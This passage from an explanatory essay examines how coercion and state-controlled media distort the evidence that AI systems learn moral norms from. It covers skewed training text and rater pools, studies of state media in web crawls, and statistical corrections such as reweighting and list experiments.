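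Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) suggests approaching moral questions more like scientific ones, by removing bias and conducting experiments in living, which test a principle by having people live by it. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, applies this idea to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried systems of free labour after abolishing slavery. Freed people contested the terms, and their resistance helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. A former owner might have thought freedom meant working for wages on the same plantation, while a freed family might have wanted land of its own. Anderson concludes that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret the experiment.

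This fits the earlier result that refusal under threat is much stronger evidence than obedience. Anyone who escaped from slavery risked terrible punishment, so an escape was strong evidence against Fitzhugh, while the obedience of those who stayed was almost no evidence for him. But slavery is one institution, and better reasoning wasn't the only thing that ended it. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by force, and the United States abolished slavery after a civil war. Anderson's account is more convincing as an explanation of what the powerful overlooked than as a general theory of how norms improve.

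### When a bad origin counts against a norm

Someone who rejects a norm merely because it began badly commits the genetic fallacy. A stolen thermometer can still give the right temperature. But if someone has painted the number 37 on a toy thermometer, a doctor can learn nothing from its reading, because it would be 37 whether or not the patient had a fever. A debunking history succeeds when it shows that a belief or norm is like the toy because it would have been much the same whether or not it was true or useful. The belief or norm may still happen to be true or useful, just as the patient may happen to have a temperature of 37.

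Newton's early approval of the slave trade is easy to debunk in this way, because a man of his time and occupation would probably have approved of it no matter how much the enslaved suffered. The rule against eating before one's father is similar if a father could expel disobedient sons, since he would have had a reason to enforce the rule whether or not it helped his family.

But abolitionists' beliefs also had causes. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, connects the British campaign of the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. If a lost war helped turn people in Britain against the slave trade, someone could try to debunk their opposition too.

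Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, responds by looking at how a society changed its norms, without first assuming which norms are better. If people changed their minds through learning or discovery, for example by reducing bias or trying a new way of living, that is some reason to think the change was progress. The war might have prompted people to look at what happened on slave ships, which would support abolition, or it might just have made opposition fashionable, which would not. But it may be impossible to identify bias without some moral judgement, since a slave trader could complain that pity had biased his critics.

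A norm's origin also matters less once its function has changed. Leaders of the French Third Republic introduced secular primary schools partly to turn peasants into loyal republicans, as Singh and colleagues mention, but a parent today may value the school because her daughter learns to read there. Change can also make a norm worse. Under the Incas, a labour tax called the *mit'a* supported priests and the king, but it also helped to build cities and run a postal service. The Spanish version made communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. A learner that relied on the Inca history would have judged the Spanish version far too favourably.

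### Four signs

A learner that can't rely on origins could compare how a norm behaves with what each account predicts.

| Sign | If the norm carries useful knowledge | If it serves the powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays and who gains | Mostly the same people | The enforcers gain and others pay |
| Whether people who can leave keep it | Many keep it | Many drop it |
| Whether unconnected societies converge on it | Yes, if they face the same problem | Mainly where power is distributed similarly |
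| Whether it shifts when power shifts | Usually not | Yes, in favour of the newly powerful |

Costs and gains are easiest to compare when a norm moves food, labour or money from one person to another. At Alanya, any fisherman could get a good spot or a bad one, whereas the Kachin hind legs always went to the chief. Amana, an American commune, was a mixed case. Its elders used supernatural threats and indoctrination to enforce communal sharing. The elders gained authority, and other members may have gained from the sharing. The comparison is harder in the maize village, where the learner would see the work of soaking but not the illnesses it prevented.

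People who leave can reveal which parts of a set of rules they want. On merchant ships, the law let captains use force, and the rules favoured them. Pirates, many of whom had been merchant sailors, shared ownership of their ships and had more democratic rules. They still had rules, so their departure is evidence that they objected to the captain's power, not to order on a ship. But people can also leave useful knowledge behind. When Europeans adopted maize without the custom of soaking it, many who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. And if leaving means losing one's family, those who stay and keep the norm may be obeying under another threat.

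Convergence looks like good evidence for rules about property, sharing and murder, which appear in some form across human societies. But Singh and colleagues also report food taboos that favour men or elders in South America, Australia, Tanzania and Papua New Guinea. Slavery is an even stronger counterexample. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed Brown, people questioned slavery in many civilisations and slaves sometimes attacked it, but no moral campaign against it endured until the British movement of the 1700s. A learner that counted societies would have approved of slavery and treated abolition as a local anomaly. It would do better to check whether a norm appears both where a few people hold power and where power is evenly spread. A ban on murder would probably pass this test, which the Kachin tribute fails.

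A useful rule can depend on powerful enforcers, so a norm's decline after a change in power can also be a misleading sign of domination. Norms of respect for elders in East Asia have weakened as older people have lost authority, which suggests that their authority had helped sustain those norms. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the rules controlling warfare broke down after young men obtained shotguns and M16 rifles in the 1990s, but it would be odd to infer from this that limits on killing had been a form of domination. The Enga's leaders have been trying to restore order, partly through the church.

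What people do after the old enforcers have gone is more informative. When colonial control retreated from the island of Ambae in Vanuatu, the adult men of one village wrote their own laws against theft, assault, gossip and premarital sex, although no outsider was forcing them to. Since only the men wrote the laws, an AI learning from them would have better evidence of what the men wanted than of what the women wanted.

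These signs also depend on each other. A ruler who profits from a norm may stop people from leaving and punish anyone who studies how neighbours live, so a learner should give more weight to a comparison that the ruler couldn't influence.

### Important and silly rules in AI research

AI researchers have their own version of this dispute. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) distinguishes important rules from silly ones, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. In its mathematical model, groups with more silly rules did better, as long as those rules imposed no burden.

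Köster and colleagues tested a related idea by training artificial agents to look for berries in a simulated world. Each berry was worth 4 points, but pink ones were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate one, and it reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. Because of this delay, agents with no rules never learned to avoid the poison.

In a second version, eating a poisonous berry made an agent appear a different colour to the others. Any agent could then zap the offender, who lost 35 points while the punisher gained 15. An agent that zapped an innocent one lost 20 points. With this taboo, agents learned to avoid the poison, and once they had learned to punish, the group scored higher than it did without rules, even after subtracting the losses from zapping. The penalty came much sooner than the poison's effects, so agents could more easily connect it with the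 berry. This is good support for the defence of tradition, because the agents learned from the sanction something they couldn't discover alone.

A third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry, and these groups did better still for part of their training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found a significant benefit in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the sixth was no longer significant after they corrected for ten comparisons. Their explanation is that the extra offences gave agents more practice at punishing, a skill that works for any rule. The agents therefore became better at enforcing the important taboo, and others learned to obey it sooner. The benefit was temporary, but it could last in a human society, which always has children who are still learning.

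Eating the harmless berry brought the same punishment as eating the poisonous one, which is a problem for treating a sanction as a mark of importance. The researchers also chose the taboos, so no agent could create a rule for its own benefit, and the experiment leaves out the process that Singh and colleagues describe. A taboo that reserved the best berries for one agent might have given the others just as much practice at punishing.

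Joel Leibo, who helped run this experiment, thinks people have the same difficulty as the agents. He and his colleagues argue that members of a culture can't reliably tell its important rules from its silly ones, because people punish breaches of both in the same way and feel strongly about both. If they are right, asking people which of their norms matter won't be enough to identify the valuable ones. Comparing societies could still help, though the person comparing them also grew up in a culture and may mistake its silly rules for important ones.

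Hadfield, another of the berry researchers, wants AI agents to learn a group's norms from what its members punish (*Alignment is social*, 2025). She argues that competition between groups has favoured institutions that are stable but adaptable, which is close to Hayek's view. An agent using her method in a Kachin chief's village would learn to hand over the hind legs, but it would need other evidence to tell whether this made the villagers better off.

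The mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues treats norms as adaptations to an environment. At any time, the environment has an optimal set of values, and people gradually learn to move towards it. A person's direct utility is

exp(−β × distance²),

where distance measures how far her values are from the optimum. With the default β of 2, someone half a unit away gets 61 percent of the maximum, and someone a full unit away gets 14 percent. This is reasonable for norms that solve shared problems, such as how to divide work or avoid collisions.

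However, the environment could also include a slaveholder with a whip. Anyone who refused to accept slavery would then be far from the optimum, and the model would treat her low utility as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary. Their model can estimate how much utility a person loses by resisting a norm she lives under, but a learner would need separate evidence to decide whether she or the norm should change.

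## Whose words reach the training text

In the American South before the Civil War, defenders of slavery published sermons, books and editorials, while several states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write. A language model trained on the surviving writing would learn much more about what slaveholders thought than what enslaved people thought. If a shopkeeper who hated slavery praised it in a letter to the local paper to avoid losing customers, and twenty other papers reprinted the letter, the model could train on twenty-one copies of an opinion he didn't hold.

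The enslaved people are missing from the training text as authors, the shopkeeper is a coerced author, and the reprints add copies of the same text. These three distortions affect a learner's evidence differently, though complaints about biased training text often treat them as one.

In an invented town, 30 of the 100 adults favour a rule that wives must obey their husbands, and 70 oppose it. Half of the adults (5 who favour the rule and 45 who oppose it) can't write or have nowhere to publish. If the other 50 each published an honest letter, the letters would split 25 to 25, and support would appear to be 50 percent. But 20 of those 25 opponents are afraid and write in favour, so the split is 45 to 5, and apparent support is 90 percent. The newspaper then prints each favourable letter four times and each opposing letter once, which raises apparent support to 97 percent.

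Deleting the copies would bring the figure back to 90 percent. If a learner could also identify the 20 frightened authors and exclude their letters, 25 letters in favour and 5 against would remain. The figure would still be 83 percent, because nobody printed what those 20 really thought. If the learner also had data showing that only one opponent in five dared to dissent, it could correctly infer from the 5 critical letters that there were 25 opponents among the writers. But no calculation of this kind can estimate the views of the other 50 adults, who published nothing.

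### From author to training set

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic objects to the doctors' habit of asking husbands to approve their wives' treatment. She may have no time to write about it, or her language may have hardly any websites, and in either case she would be a missing author. If the government owns both the clinic and the local paper, she may write about the clinic's new beds instead, which would make her a coerced author.

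In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that a bigger collection of web text wouldn't necessarily be more diverse, since young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of it.

If the nurse does publish her complaint, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) still has to collect it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. If the complaint appears in a newspaper that tells crawlers not to collect its pages, it would be missing from the training text even though anyone can read it.

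Developers also discard much of what the crawlers collect. A blocklist removes any page that contains a forbidden word, so it could easily remove an article about gynaecology. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist used for one large collection disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. A quality filter scores pages by how closely they resemble writing the developer considers good. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested one on American high-school newspapers, and it gave higher scores to papers from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. A filter like that might well score the health ministry's press release above the nurse's complaint. Developers have changed their filters since, so these results show how filtering can go wrong but aren't a guide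 to what it removes today.

Developers next delete copies, though not always all of them. FineWeb, an open collection of more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text, removes copies within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can appear many times. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 79 million English articles by state media outlets from FineWeb. When they kept only the latest version from each web address, 21 million remained, so the average article had appeared nearly four times. They also compared 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59 percent were identical, while the rest differed only in headers, footers or layout. FineWeb's developers left these copies in because models trained on text with all the copies removed had performed worse.

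### Choosing the raters

In post-training, raters compare a model's answers, and the same distortions can arise. The ratings leave out the views of people the developer never recruits. A rater who marks down an answer because the guidelines tell her to may not be expressing her own view, much like the students whom Jones and Harris's instructor told to argue for Castro. If a few raters each judge thousands of answers, their opinions count many times over, as copied text does.

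*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some of the choices developers have to make, such as whether raters should represent the wider population and whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. Developers' technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all. Removing such raters may exclude careless ones, but it may also exclude anyone who disagrees with the majority.

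Choosing which raters to include can change the results considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data on harmful answers. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues think many ratings don't express a preference at all, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it. A learner should give these answers little weight, even though nobody coerced the raters.

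Recruiting more people helps only if they come from more places. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which 23,404 people compared 28 models. The researchers were unusually careful to recruit by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but all of the participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, so the nurse could take part only if her clinic was in one of those countries.

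### Whose opinions models now reflect

Another approach is to compare a model's answers to survey questions with people's answers. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues popularised this method in 2023 with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which used American opinion polls. They found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and that models poorly reflected the opinions of people over 65.

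Later researchers have used the same polls and reached different conclusions about who is overrepresented. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 poll questions, turned their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings).

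Elle measured the models' opinions, not the raters', so the results don't show that the raters were mostly Southerners. Christian and colleagues found that reward models also inherit some values from pretraining. These seven models date from 2023, so newer ones may match different groups.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares models' estimates of public opinion with survey results across countries. It uses 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers politics, religion and ethics in 66 countries. Eight models estimated the share of people who would choose each answer. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for a yes-or-no question it is 1 minus the gap between the estimated share and the survey share. If 80 percent of a country's people say yes and the model estimates 60 percent, the score is 0.8.

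GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, had the highest average score, 0.86. Scores varied considerably by country. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. If every question had been yes-or-no, these scores would mean average gaps of about 10 and 21 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.82 for China when the researchers asked in English.

Liu and colleagues suggest that English and Spanish text is so common online that models absorb the dominant views of countries such as the United States and Chile. The absence of other people's writing could therefore explain much of the pattern. But DeepSeek-R1 also scored surprisingly well for Slovakia and Mongolia, so the amount of text in a country's language can't explain all of it.

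National averages can also hide the fact that some groups within a country are missing from the training text. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that Chinese and American models both failed to capture the range of opinion among people of similar income or education. A model might match average Egyptian opinion quite well and still fail to predict the nurse's views.

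### Six studies of state-controlled media

Survey comparisons can't identify which distortion caused a mismatch. The best evidence on coerced authors comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six studies. Most of them concern Chinese "state-coordinated media", the researchers' term for news that the state scripts or curates.

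The researchers began by searching the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for documents that shared distinctive five-word sequences with state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. That is about 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia, which Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes as a more independent source on Chinese politics. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. A model trained on very little state media overall can therefore still get much of its information about a particular leader from it.

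Commercial developers rarely publish their training text, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state phrases. The researchers gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase, and the models completed it 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training text, though some could have come from critics quoting the government.

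In the third study, an experiment, the team continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated articles. After training on as few as 6,400 of these, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time when prompted in Chinese. For example, the original called China an autocracy, while the retrained model denied this and said that China's socialist system was a form of democracy. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

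Because the researchers added the text themselves, this study shows that state-coordinated text can cause a model's answers to change, at least in one fairly old model. It doesn't show how much such text influences a commercial model, where it would be mixed in with all the other training data. The researchers also warn that recently added documents have more influence than earlier ones, so the same 6,400 articles might have had a much smaller effect if they had come at the start of training.

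The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine human raters, who didn't know which answer came from which language, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Questions from real users produced the same pattern, as did questions about Russia and North Korea in those countries' languages. The gap was wider for larger models. These comparisons are good evidence that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't show why. Censorship may have removed criticism from the Chinese training text, but Chinese authors may also think better of China's government than English-speaking authors do.

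Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found something similar with a less direct method. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. In Chinese, the descriptions were relatively favourable to figures who supported China and harsh towards its critics. But the region where a company built its model also mattered, and Buyl and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of training text from the effect of the company's other choices, such as its moderation policies. These effects are especially hard to separate in Chinese models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a model may avoid criticising the government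 whatever it learned in pretraining.

The last study by Waight and colleagues covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. The lower a country's media freedom, the more answers in its own language tended to favour the government compared with answers in English. Where the media were free, the answers differed little, and in some cases those in the local language were slightly less favourable. The researchers describe this result as correlational. Countries with censored media may also be poorer or have less text online, and either could affect the answers.

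The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then nearly all the commercial models it had tested were obsolete. The team therefore repeated its analyses on newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and Good Authority reports that the findings held. When the team tested GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, local-language answers again favoured governments more where the media were less free. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to the older models, but the new results are still correlations and don't establish its cause.

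The six studies together make a good case that state control of the media affects models through their training text. The team has no evidence that governments intended this. A censor who stops a newspaper from criticising a minister may care only about its readers, and the effect on a chatbot years later could be an accident.

### State media in web crawls

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a much broader audit of state media in training text. They used a database that classifies outlets by how much the state controls their ownership, funding and editorial decisions. State media in this sense include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The team found 118 million state media articles, from 136 countries and in 114 languages, in FineWeb and its multilingual companion.

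State media's share of the text depended heavily on the language.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

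The Uyghur figure is high, but only about 10 percent of all Uyghur pages definitely came from controlled outlets. The database had no label for the rest. The audit also counts outlets from any country that publishes in a language, so Uyghur state media need not be Chinese. Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori have high shares because independent public broadcasters write much of what exists online in those languages. If other speakers rarely publish, even an honest broadcaster will strongly influence what a model learns about them.

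In English, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025 (using each outlet's 2025 label throughout). There were two sudden changes. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones stayed about the same. In 2024, independent outlets began blocking crawlers, and the number of pages from them fell several-fold. If a crawl has 60 pages from controlled outlets and 40 from independent ones, and the 40 fall to 5, the controlled share rises from 60 to 92 percent even though controlled outlets haven't published more.

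Controlled and independent state media together made up 0.36 percent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled share gives about 0.14 percent for controlled outlets in 2013 and 0.18 percent in 2025. Their share of English pages therefore rose only slightly, while independent state outlets nearly disappeared. A model can still learn from private newspapers, which the audit doesn't count, unless those have also blocked crawlers. Li and colleagues point out that state media may have more influence than their small share suggests, because they are usually free to read and people often regard them as authoritative. They also think state media's share of news pages alone would be a more appropriate measure, but they didn't calculate it.

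One government can publish far more than another on a particular subject. The team compared articles by government-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets and found 215,984 in English from Russia but only 4,066 from Ukraine. The Russian outlets claimed that Crimea had "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets said that Russia had annexed it. A learner that judged opinion by counting these articles would give the Russian government's position about 53 times the weight of the Ukrainian government's, even if none of the articles were duplicates.

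The audit's figure for Chinese, 0.2 percent, is surprisingly low, at about an eighth of the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams searched different collections and counted different things. The audit counted pages on state media's own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for state wording on any site.

Other outlets can spread a government's words without copying a whole article. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimated that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had used it, the state media's use caused theirs in 24.2 percent of cases on average. The figure was about the same for Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station. A learner that treated the station as a separate source would therefore count some of the government's statements twice, and deleting duplicate pages wouldn't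 prevent this.

State media can also affect an answer without being in the training text, because many chatbots look up documents before they reply. Li and colleagues tested this with four older models and 720 questions about disputed territories. Giving a model articles from one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English, presumably meant for foreigners. Giving it articles from all the countries involved made its answers more consistent across languages but less consistent with Wikipedia.

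### From governments to moral norms

Most of this evidence concerns attitudes to governments. A model that praises China's leaders in Chinese and criticises them in English might still give the same advice in both languages about caring for elderly parents. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders, institutions and politics, so their results don't show whether state control similarly affects what models learn about family, religion or sex. It might, since governments also publish entertainment and advice on how to live.

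Coerced norms about private life may also be much harder to find in text. When a ministry scripts an article, it leaves wording that researchers can search for. No ministry scripted the Malagasy rule that a father must eat first. Someone who resents the rule could still praise it in her own words because her relatives will read what she writes. Her praise wouldn't match any list of phrases or come from a government website.

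The comparison by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how language affects a model's answers to the moral questions in the World Values Survey. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised the eight models' average score for China from 0.81 to 0.84. Asking in German raised the score for Germany from 0.84 to 0.86, so text in a country's language seems to carry some information about its people's opinions even where the press is free.

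The result for China is harder to interpret. It may mean that models learn what Chinese people really think from Chinese text, including some sincere approval of the government. But people may feel the same pressure when they answer a survey as when they write, and a model that learned from their public statements would then match their survey answers without matching their private opinions. The researchers in the Saudi study could check for this because their list experiment let men support women's work without revealing that they did. The same check in China would need a separate list experiment for each norm, and the respondents may have good reason to doubt that their answers are anonymous.

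## Ways to discount coerced norms and coerced text

A developer who suspects that coercion has distorted its evidence could give some authors more weight than others, remove suspect text, estimate how fear affected what people said, or question people again under better protection. It could also stop inferring values and write down standards instead. These corrections require different information, and correcting one distortion can make another worse.

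| Correction | What the developer needs to know | What it can repair | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting authors | Who wrote each text, and each group's share of the population | Groups that publish too little | It amplifies anything those groups wrote out of fear |
| Removing sources | Which texts are coerced or copied | Copies and scripted text | It can't restore what the authors would have written |
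| Modelling the sanction | How often fear changes what people say | Coerced speech and behaviour | A small error about fear causes a large error about values |
| Asking under protection | How to reach people and convince them they are safe | Coerced speech, and some missing authors | People may distrust the protection, and the method adds errors of its own |
| Stating standards | What the standards should be | Any distortion in the evidence, since it doesn't use the evidence | The standards may be wrong, or may not cover the norm |

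### Reweighting authors

Pollsters routinely reweight responses. If a poll reaches too few young people, the pollster counts each young person's answer more heavily until the weighted sample matches the population's age mix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country contains two groups. Group A is 10 percent of the population but writes 900 of every 1,000 texts about some norm, and 80 percent of its texts approve of the norm. Group B is the other 90 percent of the population and writes the other 100 texts, 30 percent of which approve. A learner that counts texts finds 720 + 30 = 750 approving ones and estimates approval at 75 percent.

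To match the population, the learner can weight each text by its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the texts. The weight is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, for group A and 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, for group B, so one text from B counts as much as 81 from A. Approval is now

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

This is the right answer if the writers in each group are typical of the group and write what they think.

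It is also a less precise answer, because it depends almost entirely on 100 texts. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted texts that would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights = 1,000² / 8,111 ≈ 123.

The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 8. Collecting another million texts from group A would hardly reduce it.

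Now suppose that half of B's opponents are afraid and write that they approve. B's texts then split 65 to 35 in favour of the norm, although nobody in B has changed their mind. The raw figure rises only from 75 to 78.5 percent, since B wrote so little, but the reweighted figure rises from 35 to 66.5 percent. Reweighting gives every frightened author nine times the weight, so it multiplies the effect of the fear by nine.

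The reweighted figure is still closer to the truth than the raw one, but because it looks representative, a developer may trust it more than it deserves. Leaving the texts unweighted isn't neutral either. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who makes no assumptions about the population implicitly assumes that the sample is good enough as it is.

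Reweighting is much easier with ratings than with pretraining text, because a developer can ask raters about their age, sex and income but can rarely learn these things about whoever wrote a web page. With either, reweighting helps only if the members of a group who appear in the data resemble those who don't. For example, the few women who publish in a place where most women can't read may have unusually tolerant families.

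### Removing sources

As with the letters about wifely obedience, deleting coerced texts doesn't reveal what their writers thought. If the learner deleted exactly the 35 frightened texts in group B, 30 approving and 35 critical texts would remain, and the reweighted total would be about 50 percent. That is closer to the true figure of 35 percent than 66.5 percent is, but still well above it.

No real filter would be this accurate. If the learner deleted all 65 of B's approving texts as suspect, it would discard 30 sincere opinions and estimate approval at 8 percent. If it decided that nobody in B could write freely and deleted all of B's texts, it would estimate approval at 80 percent from A's texts alone, even though the filter was meant to protect B.

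Developers can filter text by source without deciding which opinions are sincere. Dropping the websites of government-controlled outlets, for example, would also remove many duplicate texts. But it wouldn't remove the shopkeeper's letter in praise of slavery, or a minister's claim quoted in a private newspaper. It could also delete a sizeable share of the text that exists in a small language such as Uyghur.

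Removing such text also destroys information that a model needs for other purposes, such as telling a user what the Russian government claims about Crimea. The developer might do better to keep the text and label its source, so that the model can learn what a government claims without treating the claim as public opinion. The developer would have to test whether the model keeps the two separate.

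### Modelling the sanction

A learner can correct for fear without deleting any texts if the share of opponents who write approval out of fear is known. If half of B's opponents do so, the 35 critical texts represent 70 opponents, and the estimate of total approval is 35 percent, which is correct.

A wrong guess about the fear would change the estimate considerably. If the learner assumed that a quarter of B's opponents were hiding their views, the 35 critical texts would represent about 47 opponents, and it would estimate total approval at 56 percent. If it assumed that 60 percent were hiding them, the estimate would be 19 percent. The same 1,000 texts are consistent with all these estimates. As with the compliance formula, the learner therefore needs other evidence, such as what people say when they feel safe.

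### How a list experiment works

The Saudi researchers used a list experiment to check whether men were honest about women's work, and a Russian example shows how the method works. In *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe a list experiment from January 2015 that measured support for Vladimir Putin. They randomly divided a national sample into two groups. They asked one group how many of three other politicians they supported, and the other group how many they supported of the same three plus Putin.

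The averages were 1.11 and 1.92. Because the groups were random, they should have liked the three other politicians about equally, so the difference of 0.81 should come from Putin's name. This implies that 81 percent supported him. When asked directly, 86 percent said they did, and the five-point gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Someone who supports everyone on the list, or nobody, still reveals his opinion of Putin. Researchers therefore choose the other items so that few people will accept or reject all of them. The list is also less precise than a direct question. With about 1,600 people, the estimate of Putin's support was between 85 and 88 percent using the direct question and between 70 and 91 percent using the list.

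### Support for the government in China

In 2020, researchers ran two online surveys in China, each with about 2,000 people, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. One list contained "I eat out everyday", "Being frugal is a virtue" and "I love being close to nature", and half of the respondents also saw a statement of support for Xi Jinping's leadership. The researchers chose harmless statements that nobody could easily check.

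| Opinion | Direct question (June) | List experiments (both surveys) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |
| Wouldn't protest, because of fear | About 5% | Nearly 40% |

About 64 percent of respondents said they wouldn't protest, and about 8 percent of those gave fear as the reason, which gives the 5 percent in the last row. The researchers treat the list figures for support as upper limits, because people who think the government is watching their computers may not trust a list either.

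If the figures are right, a learner can use them to model the sanction's effect. Out of 100 people, 94 say they support Xi but only 65 to 70 do. Assuming that all his real supporters say so, about four in five of the others also claim to support him. A declaration of support is then only about 1.2 times as likely to come from a supporter as from someone else, so it should hardly change the learner's estimate of whether the speaker supports him.

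Other list experiments in China found smaller gaps. One from 2018 lowered the estimate of trust in the central government from 90 to 77 percent, and a face-to-face survey in 2012–13 lowered it by 4 points. The questions, dates and samples all differed, so the surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. In the 2018 survey, people who habitually adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did. Some of the gap may therefore come from a wish to look respectable rather than fear of punishment.

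A more worrying criticism comes from Russia. Between 2020 and 2022, lists usually put Putin's support about 20 points below the direct figures, which looked like a sign of fear. But Frye and colleagues also ran placebo lists about people Russians could safely dislike. In 2021, 56 percent said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, while a list implied only 34 percent. The gap for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was just as large. Russians were probably not afraid to admit disliking Castro, so the more likely explanation is that people undercount when a list gets longer, which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. They think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they admit they can't be certain.

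In 2022, they used lists of statements instead of politicians' names, and the deflation got worse. Castro's support fell from 54 percent to 23 percent. The Chinese surveys also used lists of statements, so a gap of almost 30 points might appear there even if everyone had answered the direct question honestly.

Deflation lowers every estimate, so it can't explain the last row of the Chinese table, where the share of people who would stay away from protests out of fear went up. Careless answering could explain both results. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5, so careless answers pull every estimate towards 50 percent. If half of the respondents had done this, support for Xi would appear to fall from 94 to 72 percent, and fear would appear to rise from 5 to about 28 percent. About half of the Chinese respondents did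 fail a check for this kind of carelessness, but the results stayed much the same when the researchers excluded them. So the evidence that some Chinese respondents hide their opinions is fairly good, but a developer shouldn't rely on any particular estimate of how many do.

It would be even harder to work out which people are hiding their views. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier research on China and found conflicting results about age and education. Better-off people seemed less likely to refuse to answer a sensitive question, but more likely to answer it falsely. A list experiment only gives a figure for a whole population, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which authors to discount.

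Li and colleagues also found that false answers can distort the apparent reasons for people's opinions. In a survey with direct questions, people who benefited from wider social welfare said they trusted local officials more. In a survey with a list experiment, this relationship disappeared or reversed. Li and colleagues then tried to correct the direct answers statistically. Following the same individuals over time helped somewhat, but matching similar respondents and replacing suspect answers with statistical estimates did not.

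A list of statements could also approximate the secret ballot on whether to keep a norm's sanction. Villagers could say how many of the statements they agree with, one of which would be that the village should keep fining people who miss prayers.

### Asking the public about AI's rules

Some developers have asked the public how AI systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

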